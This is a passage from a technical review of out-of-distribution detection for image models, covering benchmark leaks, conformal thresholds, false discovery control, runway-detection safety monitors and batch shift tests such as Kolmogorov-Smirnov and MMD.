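The best detector overall was GRAM, which checks whether features in several layers of the network occur together in the usual way. At the looser threshold, it missed 36% of other foods and 20% of non-food objects. At the stricter one, it missed 55% and 37%. Its miss rate was surprisingly high for some non-food objects. In the almond task, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts even at the looser threshold.

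*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni et al., 2026) uses FPR95 differently, to mean the share of ordinary images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the shifted ones. By this definition, the FPR95 of detector A above would be at least 50%, because catching 95 of the 100 wet pictures requires lowering the threshold to the median score of the ordinary images.

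### How public benchmarks have misled

Errors in the benchmarks have made some detectors' published results look better than they should and others look worse. Choosing the detector with the best published results would save the company work, but it might not be the best detector.

Many OOD sets contain classes that the model knows. *In or Out?* (2023) documented this for the sets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet, and introduced a hand-checked replacement called NINCO. Some categories overlap, such as "hayfield" when the model knows "hay", and some images include a known class by accident, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky. If a detector correctly accepts the hay, the benchmark counts it as a miss. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) found one photograph that appears both in ImageNet and in Places, a supposedly OOD set.

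*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a worse mistake. In a test on scanned documents, the "unknown" class was memos, but both the model's training set and the data used to fit the detector still contained memos. The detector therefore rated them as more ordinary than the held-out documents of the other classes, with an AUROC of 0.326. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. Retraining 35 models in total, on documents and newsgroup posts, confirmed the cause.

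Balachandran turned this into a quick check that doesn't require retraining. The user trains a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate the supposed OOD class from the others. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly but the best detector's AUROC stays below 0.65, a leak is likely. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the pair's difficulty rather than a leak.

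This kind of leak is therefore mainly a danger for people who build their own tests by withholding a class or condition. The delivery company could easily forget to delete the stored feature vectors of the wet pictures after removing those pictures from the network's training set. The detector would then rate the wet pictures as familiar.

Pretraining causes the opposite error if the network has already seen the "unknown" classes. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) treats detecting such classes as a separate problem from detecting something new. In Techapanurak and Okatani's experiments, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised the AUROC of softmax confidence on new dog breeds from 0.61 to 0.89. ImageNet contains 118 dog breeds, including some of the five withheld ones. For new kinds of food, where they had removed the dishes that ImageNet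 contains, the AUROC rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. The overlap with ImageNet may not explain the whole difference, because the dog set has fewer pictures per class and so benefits more from pretraining in any case.

### Detectors that recognise a dataset

Some detectors combine several scores or features, using weights fitted on example OOD images. Their developers usually validate the weights on other images from the same OOD dataset. This rules out memorisation of individual images, but the detector may still have learned to recognise that dataset rather than unfamiliar images in general.

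Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters. First they fitted a detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, as is usual. Then they fitted it on the other OOD datasets in the benchmark and tested it on the same images as before. They did this with 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. The average AUROCs were:

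| What the detector fits on OOD images | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, dataset withheld | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One constant, chosen on a separate validation dataset | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weights for all features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

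On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting all features disappeared when the detector was tested on an entirely new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on new datasets than an unfitted one.

The size of the loss follows from a simple formula. Let Δ be the average shift in the feature vectors of the new OOD dataset relative to ordinary images, in standard deviations, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the datasets used for fitting. Express detection as d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a linear detector whose ordinary and OOD features have the same covariance, the loss in d′ is

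‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Suppose fog shifts the features by 3 standard deviations and cos θ is 0.4. On fog, a detector fitted on fog has a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98, while a detector fitted on the other conditions has a d′ of 1.2 and an AUROC of 0.80. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

The drop in AUROC depended more on what information the detector received than on how many parameters it fitted. Lee and Kang gave one detector 13 inputs computed from an image's distances to the classes, in class order, and gave a second detector 13 inputs computed from the same distances sorted by size. On ImageNet, AUROC dropped by 0.11 for the first detector and by 0.02 for the second, whose inputs did not identify which classes an image resembled.

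A detector trained on one kind of change in appearance can also perform poorly on another. Gabetni and colleagues trained a detector on an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted images. When the shifted images came from ImageNet-V2, a later re-collection of ImageNet, the detector identified other ImageNet-V2 images with an AUROC of 0.96. When they instead had artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions, its AUROC on ImageNet-V2 was 0.63. A detector trained on images with artificial rain may therefore not work on images of real rain.

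One can also avoid the problem by taking the OOD images from the same source as the ordinary ones. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with 2,597 images in ImageNet's validation set that a recent relabelling had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found a known class in 962 images and could not settle on a label for another 980. The remaining 655 show things from outside the classes, such as a small freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

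The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k are very hard to detect. With the same network and the best of 21 detectors for each set, FPR95 was 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 17% on NINCO. Vision-language models, which compare images with written labels, did better when also given a list of plausible wrong answers written by a language model, but none had an FPR95 below 51%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the unknown objects, the best model's FPR95 fell to 6%. This shows that the model's features were good enough for detection, but people looking for an unknown gap in a dataset won't have those names.

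The set removes the differences in source that a detector could exploit, but ImageNet's original checkers also mistook its pictures for a known class, and the comparison with NINCO can't separate the effects of the two. The small number of pictures is less of a problem. The standard error of a miss rate measured on n independent images is at most 1/(2√n), or two percentage points for 655 images. The company's 688 wet pictures would give similar precision if they were independent, but if they all come from 12 rainy days, the uncertainty is much larger.

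### Where the leading methods stand

The table gives the best AUROC on several current benchmarks, all with ImageNet as the ordinary data. The semantic results are from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who used a large network, EVA02-L, and 21 detectors. The covariate results are from Gabetni and colleagues, who used a smaller network and 14 detectors that need no examples of the shift.

| Shift | Test images | Best AUROC | Type of score that won |
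|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Plants | 0.998 | features and outputs combined |
| Semantic | NINCO | 0.97 | Mahalanobis variant |
| Semantic | ImageNet-OOD | 0.96 | features |
| Semantic | Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.84 | Mahalanobis variant |
| Covariate | Artistic renditions | 0.87 | features and outputs combined |
| Covariate | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 0.80 | outputs |
| Covariate | AI-generated pictures | 0.61 | Mahalanobis variant |
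| Covariate | ImageNet-V2 | 0.59 | Mahalanobis distance |

Even these figures are optimistic, since each comes from the best of many detectors, picked after seeing the results. Detectors now recognize clearly new objects well, but they can barely detect small changes in appearance in single images. The ImageNet-V2 result is the most worrying for someone auditing a dataset, because classifiers lose accuracy on re-collected sets like it. Generative methods reached only 0.63 on ImageNet-V2. A supervised detector reached 0.91, but it did worse than several others on artistic renditions.

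Detectors rank differently on different datasets. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors for vision-language models on 17 sets of ordinary images. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. Changing only the vision-language model changed which detector performed best in seven of 13 cases.

They trace much of this to two signals in the model's outputs: how strongly the image matches its best class, and how far that class stands out from the rest. Softmax confidence uses only the second, which works well on ImageNet, where an ordinary picture tends to match one class much better than the others. On a set of 200 bird species, the strength of the match separated ordinary from OOD images almost perfectly, and the largest logit had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for softmax confidence.

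The ranking of detectors changes even more on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors and concluded that results on everyday photographs are probably a poor basis for choosing one. In *SABRE* (2026), confidence-based detectors ranked at the top on everyday photographs but did worse than chance on tissue images, while density-based detectors stayed reliable.

Scores based on features or density are a reasonable first choice, given their results on tissue, in the sorting machine and on Fi-ImageNet-1k. However, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images containing foreign marks, and found that detection depended on the mark's colour. Feature-based scores lost more performance than confidence-based ones when the colour changed. The delivery company should therefore vary details such as colour within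 each withheld condition, for example by including wet streets under both white and orange lamps.

### A test protocol

A reviewer could require the following from anyone who relies on a detector:

1. List the gaps you fear. For each, withhold the most similar condition for which you have pictures, including at least one change in appearance, one kind of object and one complete source, such as a town or camera.
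2. Remove the withheld pictures and their near-duplicates from everything you fit: the network, the stored feature vectors, the score's constants and the threshold.
3. Split the ordinary pictures by source, and report how many separate sources each part contains.
4. Fix the score and the threshold before looking at the withheld pictures. If the score has a constant to tune on OOD images, use a different withheld condition for that.
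5. For each condition, report the share of pictures missed at the threshold you will use, and the false alarm rate on ordinary pictures from new sources. Calculate the uncertainty from the number of sources, not pictures. Give the AUROC as well, but not alone.
6. Sort the missed pictures by what they show.
7. Train a labelled classifier to separate each withheld condition from the ordinary pictures. If it succeeds where the detector fails, check for a leak before blaming the detector.
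8. For a pretrained network, state what is known about its training data, and include some pictures taken after its release.
9. Repeat the test whenever the network, the score or the camera changes.

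## Setting the alarm threshold, with a runway detection example

The delivery company has to choose a threshold score above which it flags a picture. The usual choice is a quantile of the reference set's scores. For example, if the reference set has 1,000 pictures and the company puts the threshold just above the 950th lowest score, 50 reference pictures lie above it, and the company can expect to flag about 5% of ordinary pictures in use. This calculation uses no unusual pictures, so it sets the false alarm rate but doesn't measure how many gaps the detector will catch.

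### From a quantile to a p-value

A threshold only gives a yes or a no. A conformal p-value also shows how unusual a score is compared with the reference set:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of reference images. If 11 of the 1,000 reference pictures score at least as high as a new one, p is 12/1,001, or about 0.012. To aim for a false alarm rate α, the company flags every picture with p ≤ α.

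Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain what this guarantees in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. If the new picture is one more ordinary picture, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance that it is among the top 50 is 50/1,001, just under 5%. This holds for any score, however its values are distributed. The 1 in the p-value's numerator counts the new picture itself. Without it, a picture that scored above the whole reference set would get a p-value of 0, which 1,000 pictures cannot justify. With n reference pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a company that wants one false alarm in 10,000 pictures needs at least 9,999 reference pictures.

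A p-value of 0.012 means that about 1.2% of ordinary pictures would score at least as high, not that the picture has a 1.2% chance of being ordinary. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a large p-value is not evidence that a picture is ordinary. A score that gives every picture the same number would always produce p = 1, so it would satisfy the guarantee but never detect anything.

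The guarantee assumes that the reference pictures and the new picture are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* that the reference pictures must be independent of the training data, which is another reason to split the pictures by street.

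Exchangeability also fails when the new pictures show conditions that the company never photographed. The detector then flags more than 5% of them, and the company wants these extra alarms.

### How far one reference set can be off

The 5% is an average over all the reference sets the company might have drawn, but it has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false alarm rate for a single reference set. If the scores vary continuously and the images are independent, it is

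Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), with ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a target of 5%, this gives:

| Reference images | Actual false alarm rate for 95% of reference sets |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Lower target false-alarm rates are harder to match accurately, because the relative spread of the actual rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of reference images and α is the target rate. With 1,000 reference images and a target of 0.1%, the actual rate has about a 5% chance of being at least three times the target.

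Novello and colleagues checked the formula on photographs of house numbers. They divided about 530,000 images into 53 reference sets of 10,000 each, chose a target false alarm rate of 10%, and measured each set's actual rate on the remaining images. The rates varied almost exactly as the formula predicts.

The company can allow for an unlucky reference set by using a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a p-value threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at or below the target with a chosen probability. With 1,000 reference pictures, a target of 5% and a probability of 90%, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.041. Bates and colleagues instead adjust the p-values to be valid at every threshold at once. At the same sample size and probability, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Both corrections make the detector miss more unusual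 pictures.

All of these figures assume independent images. If many frames come from the same street, the actual false alarm rate can be much further from its target than the table suggests.

### When unusual images are rare

Even with an accurate false alarm rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose the vehicles send back 100,000 pictures, 0.1% of which are out-of-distribution, and the detector catches 80% of those at a false alarm rate of 5%:

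| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or 1.6%, are correct. In general, if a share π of the pictures is out-of-distribution, the detector catches a share d of them, and f is the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Half of the alarms would be correct only if the false alarm rate fell to 0.08% with no loss of detection. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also means detecting fewer unusual pictures.

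The result depends strongly on how common the missing kind of picture is. If wet streets at night make up 5% of the pictures, the same detector produces 4,000 correct alarms and 4,750 false ones. The company doesn't know this share, π, in advance, so it cannot calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct from the detector's test results alone.

A vehicle that stopped at each of the 5,075 alarms would be unusable, but someone auditing the dataset can tolerate far more false alarms. Unusual pictures are 16 times as common among the flagged pictures as in the full collection, and a person can review the flagged pictures at a desk. The threshold should therefore depend on what happens after an alarm, and the company may want one threshold that raises few alarms for the vehicle and another that raises more for logged pictures.

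### Correcting for many images

Instead of limiting false alarms among ordinary pictures, the company can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pictures. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The company sorts the p-values of all m new pictures from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

and flags the k pictures with the smallest p-values. Here q is the highest false discovery rate it will accept.

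The new pictures share one reference set, so their p-values are not independent. If the reference scores happen to be low, all the new pictures look more unusual than they should. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this dependence as the main difficulty in testing many points together. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works if the ordinary pictures are independent of one another, but again only on average over reference sets.

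The correction requires a large reference set. With 1,000 reference pictures, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. For 100,000 new pictures and q = 10%, the procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 1,000 of them score above every reference picture. In the earlier example, only about 100 ordinary pictures and at most 100 unusual ones would score that high, so the company would get no alarms. To flag 80 of the unusual pictures, it would typically need more than 11,000 reference pictures, but its whole dataset has only 10,000. All 80 would also have to score above every reference picture. If there are no alarms after this correction, it may only mean that the reference set was too small.

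People auditing a dataset often want to adjust the threshold after looking at some of the flagged images, but doing so would invalidate an ordinary guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds, valid at every threshold simultaneously, on the share of flagged images that are false alarms.

### Correcting for several scores

The company may also compute several scores for each picture and flag it if any of them is too high. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets a separate 5% threshold for each of three detectors, and notes that this controls each detector's false alarms but does not guarantee a rate for the three combined. If each detector flags exactly 5% of ordinary inputs, together they flag between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their alarms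 overlap.

The simplest correction is to divide α by the number of scores K. Magesh and colleagues use a variant of Benjamini-Hochberg instead. They sort one picture's K p-values and flag it if, for any i,

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ αi / (K × C), with C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The sum in C allows for any dependence between the scores, and ε adds a margin for an unlucky reference set. With five scores, α = 5% and ε = 1, the method flags a picture if its smallest p-value is at most 0.0022 or if all five are at most 0.011, with intermediate limits for two, three or four scores. Dividing α by five and keeping the same margin would raise the limit for a single score to 0.005, making it easier to flag a picture that is unusual by only one score.

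Adding the raw scores can hide a change. If a wet street raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, their sum stays the same. In tests on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, Magesh and colleagues combined 11 scores and detected 97% to 98% of the images in each of four OOD sets, at a false alarm rate of 10%. Energy alone detected 73% to 81%, and the Mahalanobis distance from the last layer before the output detected 83% to 91%. The combination's detection rate also varied much less from one set to another, which is useful when nobody knows what the training set is missing.

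### A runway detector with three monitors

Dario and colleagues tested such thresholds in a complete system, using quantiles rather than p-values. Their runway images come from the dataset described in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), which consists mostly of images rendered from satellite imagery in Google Earth Studio.

Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images lay inside the intended domain, perhaps partly because of how the dataset's creators chose the aircraft positions. They added Gaussian noise to the centre of each permitted range, and because Gaussian noise has no upper limit, values could fall outside the range. If each of the six values independently had a 93% chance of being in range, only 65% of the images would pass all six tests.

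Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 in-domain images of 22 runways and used 1,458 in-domain images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways. They arranged three monitors in series, and the system rejects an image if any of them raises an alarm.

The first monitor checks the landing cone, the range of positions and angles of a normal approach. It compares the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with these limits:

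| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Sideways path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The written domain also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the metadata contain no weather information, so this monitor cannot check those conditions.

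The second monitor uses the four image statistics and fitted beta distributions described earlier. It follows *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, by Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center. To measure edges, they apply a filter that responds to sharp changes and calculate the share of pixels where the response is at least 25 out of 255.

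The third monitor runs after the detector and checks the detector's internal features. Dario and colleagues built boxes like those of Yahiaoui and colleagues from the last-layer values of every correct detection in the training set. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if a detection's values fall outside every box.

### Three measures of a monitor

To judge the monitors, Dario and colleagues used three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the original definitions, safety gain is the safety that a monitor adds to the system, residual hazard is the shortfall in safety that remains compared with a perfect model, and availability cost is the progress on the mission that the monitor sacrifices. Dario and colleagues treat each image separately, which reduces the measures to counts, each divided by the total number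 of images:

- Safety gain: images that the detector gets wrong and a monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard: images that the detector gets wrong and the monitors accept.
- Availability cost: images that the detector gets right and a monitor rejects.

An image counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match the correct one. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least 70% of the total area they cover.

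Safety gain plus residual hazard always equals the detector's error rate without monitors, and safety gain plus availability cost equals the share of images rejected. Guerin and colleagues stress that the measures are valid only if the test images represent the operating domain, and they say that this claim needs strong justification. The measures therefore cannot help prove that a dataset is representative.

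### Results on unseen runways

Without monitors, the detector was wrong on about 20% of the test images. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | n/a |
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% |
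| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% |
| Model features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% |
| Cone and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 21% |
| Cone and features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 27% |
| Statistics and features | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors nearly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but lowered availability by 0.311. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but reduce availability too much for a safety-critical system.

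Much of the reduction in hazard came simply from rejecting so many images, since rejecting 40.8% of them at random would have lowered the residual hazard to about 0.120. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted. The images rejected by the cone and the image statistics had nearly the same error rate as the whole test set, so these two monitors were barely better than chance at picking out errors. The feature monitor clearly did better, and it is the only one of the three that examines the detector's own behaviour.

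The first two monitors check the input, not the detector's answer, so an alarm is correct for an image from outside the landing cone even if the detector happens to find the runway. Roughly half of the availability cost, 0.159 out of 0.311, comes from such images, on which the system was never meant to work. The other two monitors rejected about a quarter of the images inside the cone.

The limits of the cone are also partly a matter of judgement. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) think the original sampling of the cone led to unrealistic landings. Their successor dataset, *LARD 2.0*, allows a yaw of up to 24° on the more distant parts of the approach but narrows the sideways path angle to 3°. They also give positions just outside the limits a separate label, because small differences in map data can move an image across the boundary.

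### Results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths, none of which the cone check can detect. The results for the image-statistics monitor alone varied greatly:

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Wrong and accepted | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
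| Out-of-focus blur, small | 24.6% | 17.3% | 34.0% |
| Out-of-focus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Excess brightness, large | 60.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 1.2% | 94.7% |
| Frosted blur, small | 27.2% | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 19.4% |
| Frosted blur, large | 40.7% | 12.4% | 71.7% |

Gaussian noise triggered alarms on practically every image, even at the lowest strength. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected almost the same share of images as it did without corruption, so the alarm rate would not have revealed the problem. Frosted blur probably shifts pixels over short distances, which hardly changes overall brightness, colours or histogram and can leave many sharp transitions in place.

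Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over a drone's camera to imitate a blurred lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed similar to those of normal flights, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, while it was at least 0.1 in the other images. A monitor without the edge measure would probably have missed the tape.

The feature monitor did not make up for the weakness on frosted blur. At medium strength, the two monitors together still accepted wrong answers on 27.5% of all images. On strong Gaussian noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the feature monitor by itself caught errors on only 4.7% of all images, possibly because the noise often prevented the detector from drawing any box.

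In heavy fog, the image-statistics monitor rejected nearly every image, although the detector was right on about 71% of them. This is a serious drawback for a landing system, which would lose many correct detections. The alarms are correct in that the fog images differ from the training images, which show only clear daylight. But they do not reveal a gap in the dataset, because the written domain excludes fog.

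### More alarms than the quantiles predict

The image-statistics monitor rejected 19.1% of the uncorrupted test set, made up of 4.1% that the detector got wrong and 15.0% that it got right. Dario and colleagues do not compare this total with the rate implied by their quantiles, so the comparison below is calculated separately from their published numbers.

If the beta curves fit the training images, the test images come from the same distribution, and the monitor cuts off 1% of each curve, then at most 4% of the test images should have at least one of the four properties in an extreme region. Dario and colleagues mention the 1% value only as an example. If the monitor cuts off 1% at each end of each curve, the limit is 8%. The observed rate is more than twice the 8% limit.

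The test images outside the intended domain do not account for the difference. The cone check rejected 20.5% of the test images, and adding the statistics raised the total to 34.9%. The statistics therefore flagged about 18% of the images inside the cone (14.4 of 79.5 percentage points), compared with about 23% of those outside it.

The excess may arise because the 22 runways shown in the 6,410 training images do not cover the range of surroundings at the 79 test runways. Snow, desert, sea and city blocks all change an image's brightness and colours. The excess could also come from poorly fitting beta curves, or from a looser cut-off than the one in the example. A cut-off of about 5% per property could explain all of it without any difference between the runways.

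Measuring the monitor's rejection rate on its own training images and on images of the five validation runways would help to separate these explanations. If it also rejects about 18% of the training images, the curves or the cut-off are responsible. If it rejects only about 4% of the training images but many more of the validation images, the validation runways differ from those in the training set. The excess could then also serve as a rough measure of how much the training set leaves uncovered.

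Conformal p-values would remove the dependence on the beta curves, but they would require more runways than the validation set has. Images of one runway resemble each other, so at best the runways are exchangeable, not the individual images. A valid p-value would therefore compare one random image of a new runway with one random image of each reference runway. With the five validation runways as the reference set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 17%, so no image could be flagged at the 5% level. The successor dataset from Bougacha and colleagues covers 260 airports, and holding back 99 of them would allow p-values as low as 1%.

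## Comparing a batch of new images with the training set

About 200 of the delivery company's 10,000 training pictures (2%) show streets at night. Suppose 20% of the pictures the vehicles take in use are night pictures. A new picture of a dry street at night resembles many of those 200, and its 50th nearest neighbour is probably another night picture, so its OOD score is low. That score is correct, because the training set contains such pictures. But night pictures are underrepresented in the training set, and no score for a single picture can measure that.

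The difference is obvious in a batch of images. A random batch of 200 new images contains about 40 night pictures, but it would contain about four if the new images matched the training set, where 2% are night pictures. At that share, the chance of getting 40 or more is roughly 10⁻²⁷. Even eight or more would be unusual, with a chance just under 5%.

A condition is under-represented if its share of the training set is too small compared with its share of the images in use. For example, night images might make up 2% of the training set but 20% of the images in use. Training minimises the average error over the training set, so errors on night images get only a tenth of the weight they would have in an average over real use. The model may still do well on night images even though they are under-represented.

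In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2019) describe a camera system that identifies products in a supermarket. Outlier detection can flag a product that the system has never encountered, but not a change in which customers suddenly buy only the cheap products, because those products are all familiar. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) call such a change a subgroup shift, and give the example of an algorithm trained on people of all ages that doctors then use mostly on the elderly.

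The company can identify night pictures without analysing pixels, because each file records the time. Counting them is a very sensitive test. A batch of only 20 images has a 0.7% chance of including three or more night pictures if their overall share is 2%, and a 79% chance if it is 20%. But the company can count only the conditions it has thought to record. For the others, it needs a test that works on the images themselves.

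### From images to a p-value

The simplest test counts how many images in the batch are flagged. If a threshold flags 5% of ordinary images, a batch of 200 should produce about ten flags, and 20 or more would be strong evidence of a change. The test works only if the missing or rare condition raises the score. More general tests compare the whole distribution of the new images with that of the reference set. Their null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution.

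Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, evaluated the main methods for comparing a batch of new images with the training set, and later studies have built on their design. The first step is to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, because statistical tests lose power when run on thousands of raw pixel values. The list can be a feature vector, an autoencoder's code or the classifier's softmax probabilities. The reduction can discard the difference that the company is looking for, as the scores for single images can.

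The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. Let F(z) be the share of images for which that number is at most z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose one feature is low in every night picture and high in every day picture. At the boundary between the two groups, F is 0.02 for the reference set and 0.20 for the new images, so Z is 0.18. If only the proportions of day and night pictures have changed, Z can't exceed the change in the night pictures' share, so no other feature could give a larger Z.

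The p-value comes from the known distribution of Z under the null hypothesis. With n reference images and m new ones, it is approximately

p ≈ 2 exp(−2Z² × nm/(n + m))

For n = 1,000, m = 200 and Z = 0.18, this gives about 0.00004.

Rabanser and colleagues test each entry of the feature vector separately, so they divide α by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With α = 5% and 32 features, the limit is 0.0016, and the gap for the night pictures is easily significant. With 2,048 features, the limit falls to 0.000024, and the same gap is no longer significant. Sun and Lampert avoid the correction by testing a single number per image, the classifier's highest softmax probability. Their test therefore works with a purchased model that outputs only its confidence.

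Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers together. It needs a measure of similarity between two images, usually

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ)

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the images. The statistic is

MMD² = (average κ within the reference set) + (average κ within the batch) − 2 × (average κ between the two)

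where the first two averages leave out each image's similarity to itself. Suppose two pictures have similarity 1 if both show day or both show night, and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.9608 within the reference set, 0.68 within the batch and 0.788 between them, so MMD² is 0.0648. If the two groups had the same proportions, it would be about 0.

The p-value for MMD usually comes from a permutation test. The company pools the 1,200 images, picks 200 at random to serve as the new batch, and recalculates the statistic, repeating this 999 times. If the two groups come from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "new" are interchangeable, so the original value should be similar to the reshuffled ones. If it exceeds all 999 of them, the p-value is 1/1,000. Each calculation involves every pair of images, about 720,000 here, so MMD becomes slow to compute for large groups.

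The third approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. The company splits both groups in two, trains on one half of each and tests on the other. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing on the held-out images. In the night example, the best possible rule is to label every night image "new" and every day image "old". This rule is right for 20% of the new images and 98% of the old ones, so its accuracy is 59% on a test set with equal numbers of each.

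Under the null hypothesis, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of one half. With 100 held-out pictures from each group, 118 correct answers out of 200 give a p-value of about 0.013. This is much weaker evidence than the KS result, partly because half of the new pictures were used to train the classifier. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, use a statistic that reflects how confident the classifier is about each image. They take the classifier's output before it is converted to a yes or no, subtract its average over one group from its average over the other, and get the p-value from a permutation test.

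### How many images a test needs

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. A larger batch increases power without raising the false alarm rate, whereas moving the threshold for single images raises or lowers both. The random variation in a batch average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many images. The size of the reference set also limits power, because nm/(n + m) in the KS formula can never exceed n. With 200 reference images, a million new images are little better than a few thousand.

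Rabanser and colleagues measured power on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. They altered test images by adding noise, rotating, shifting or zooming them, or making small changes designed to fool the classifier, and they also removed images of one class. They varied the strength of most changes and the share of images affected, and repeated each experiment on five random splits. Averaged over all these changes, the tests detected the following shares at a significance level of 5%:

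| Test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder's codes | 20% | 40% | 43% | 45% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier, old against new | 1% | 11% | 21% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

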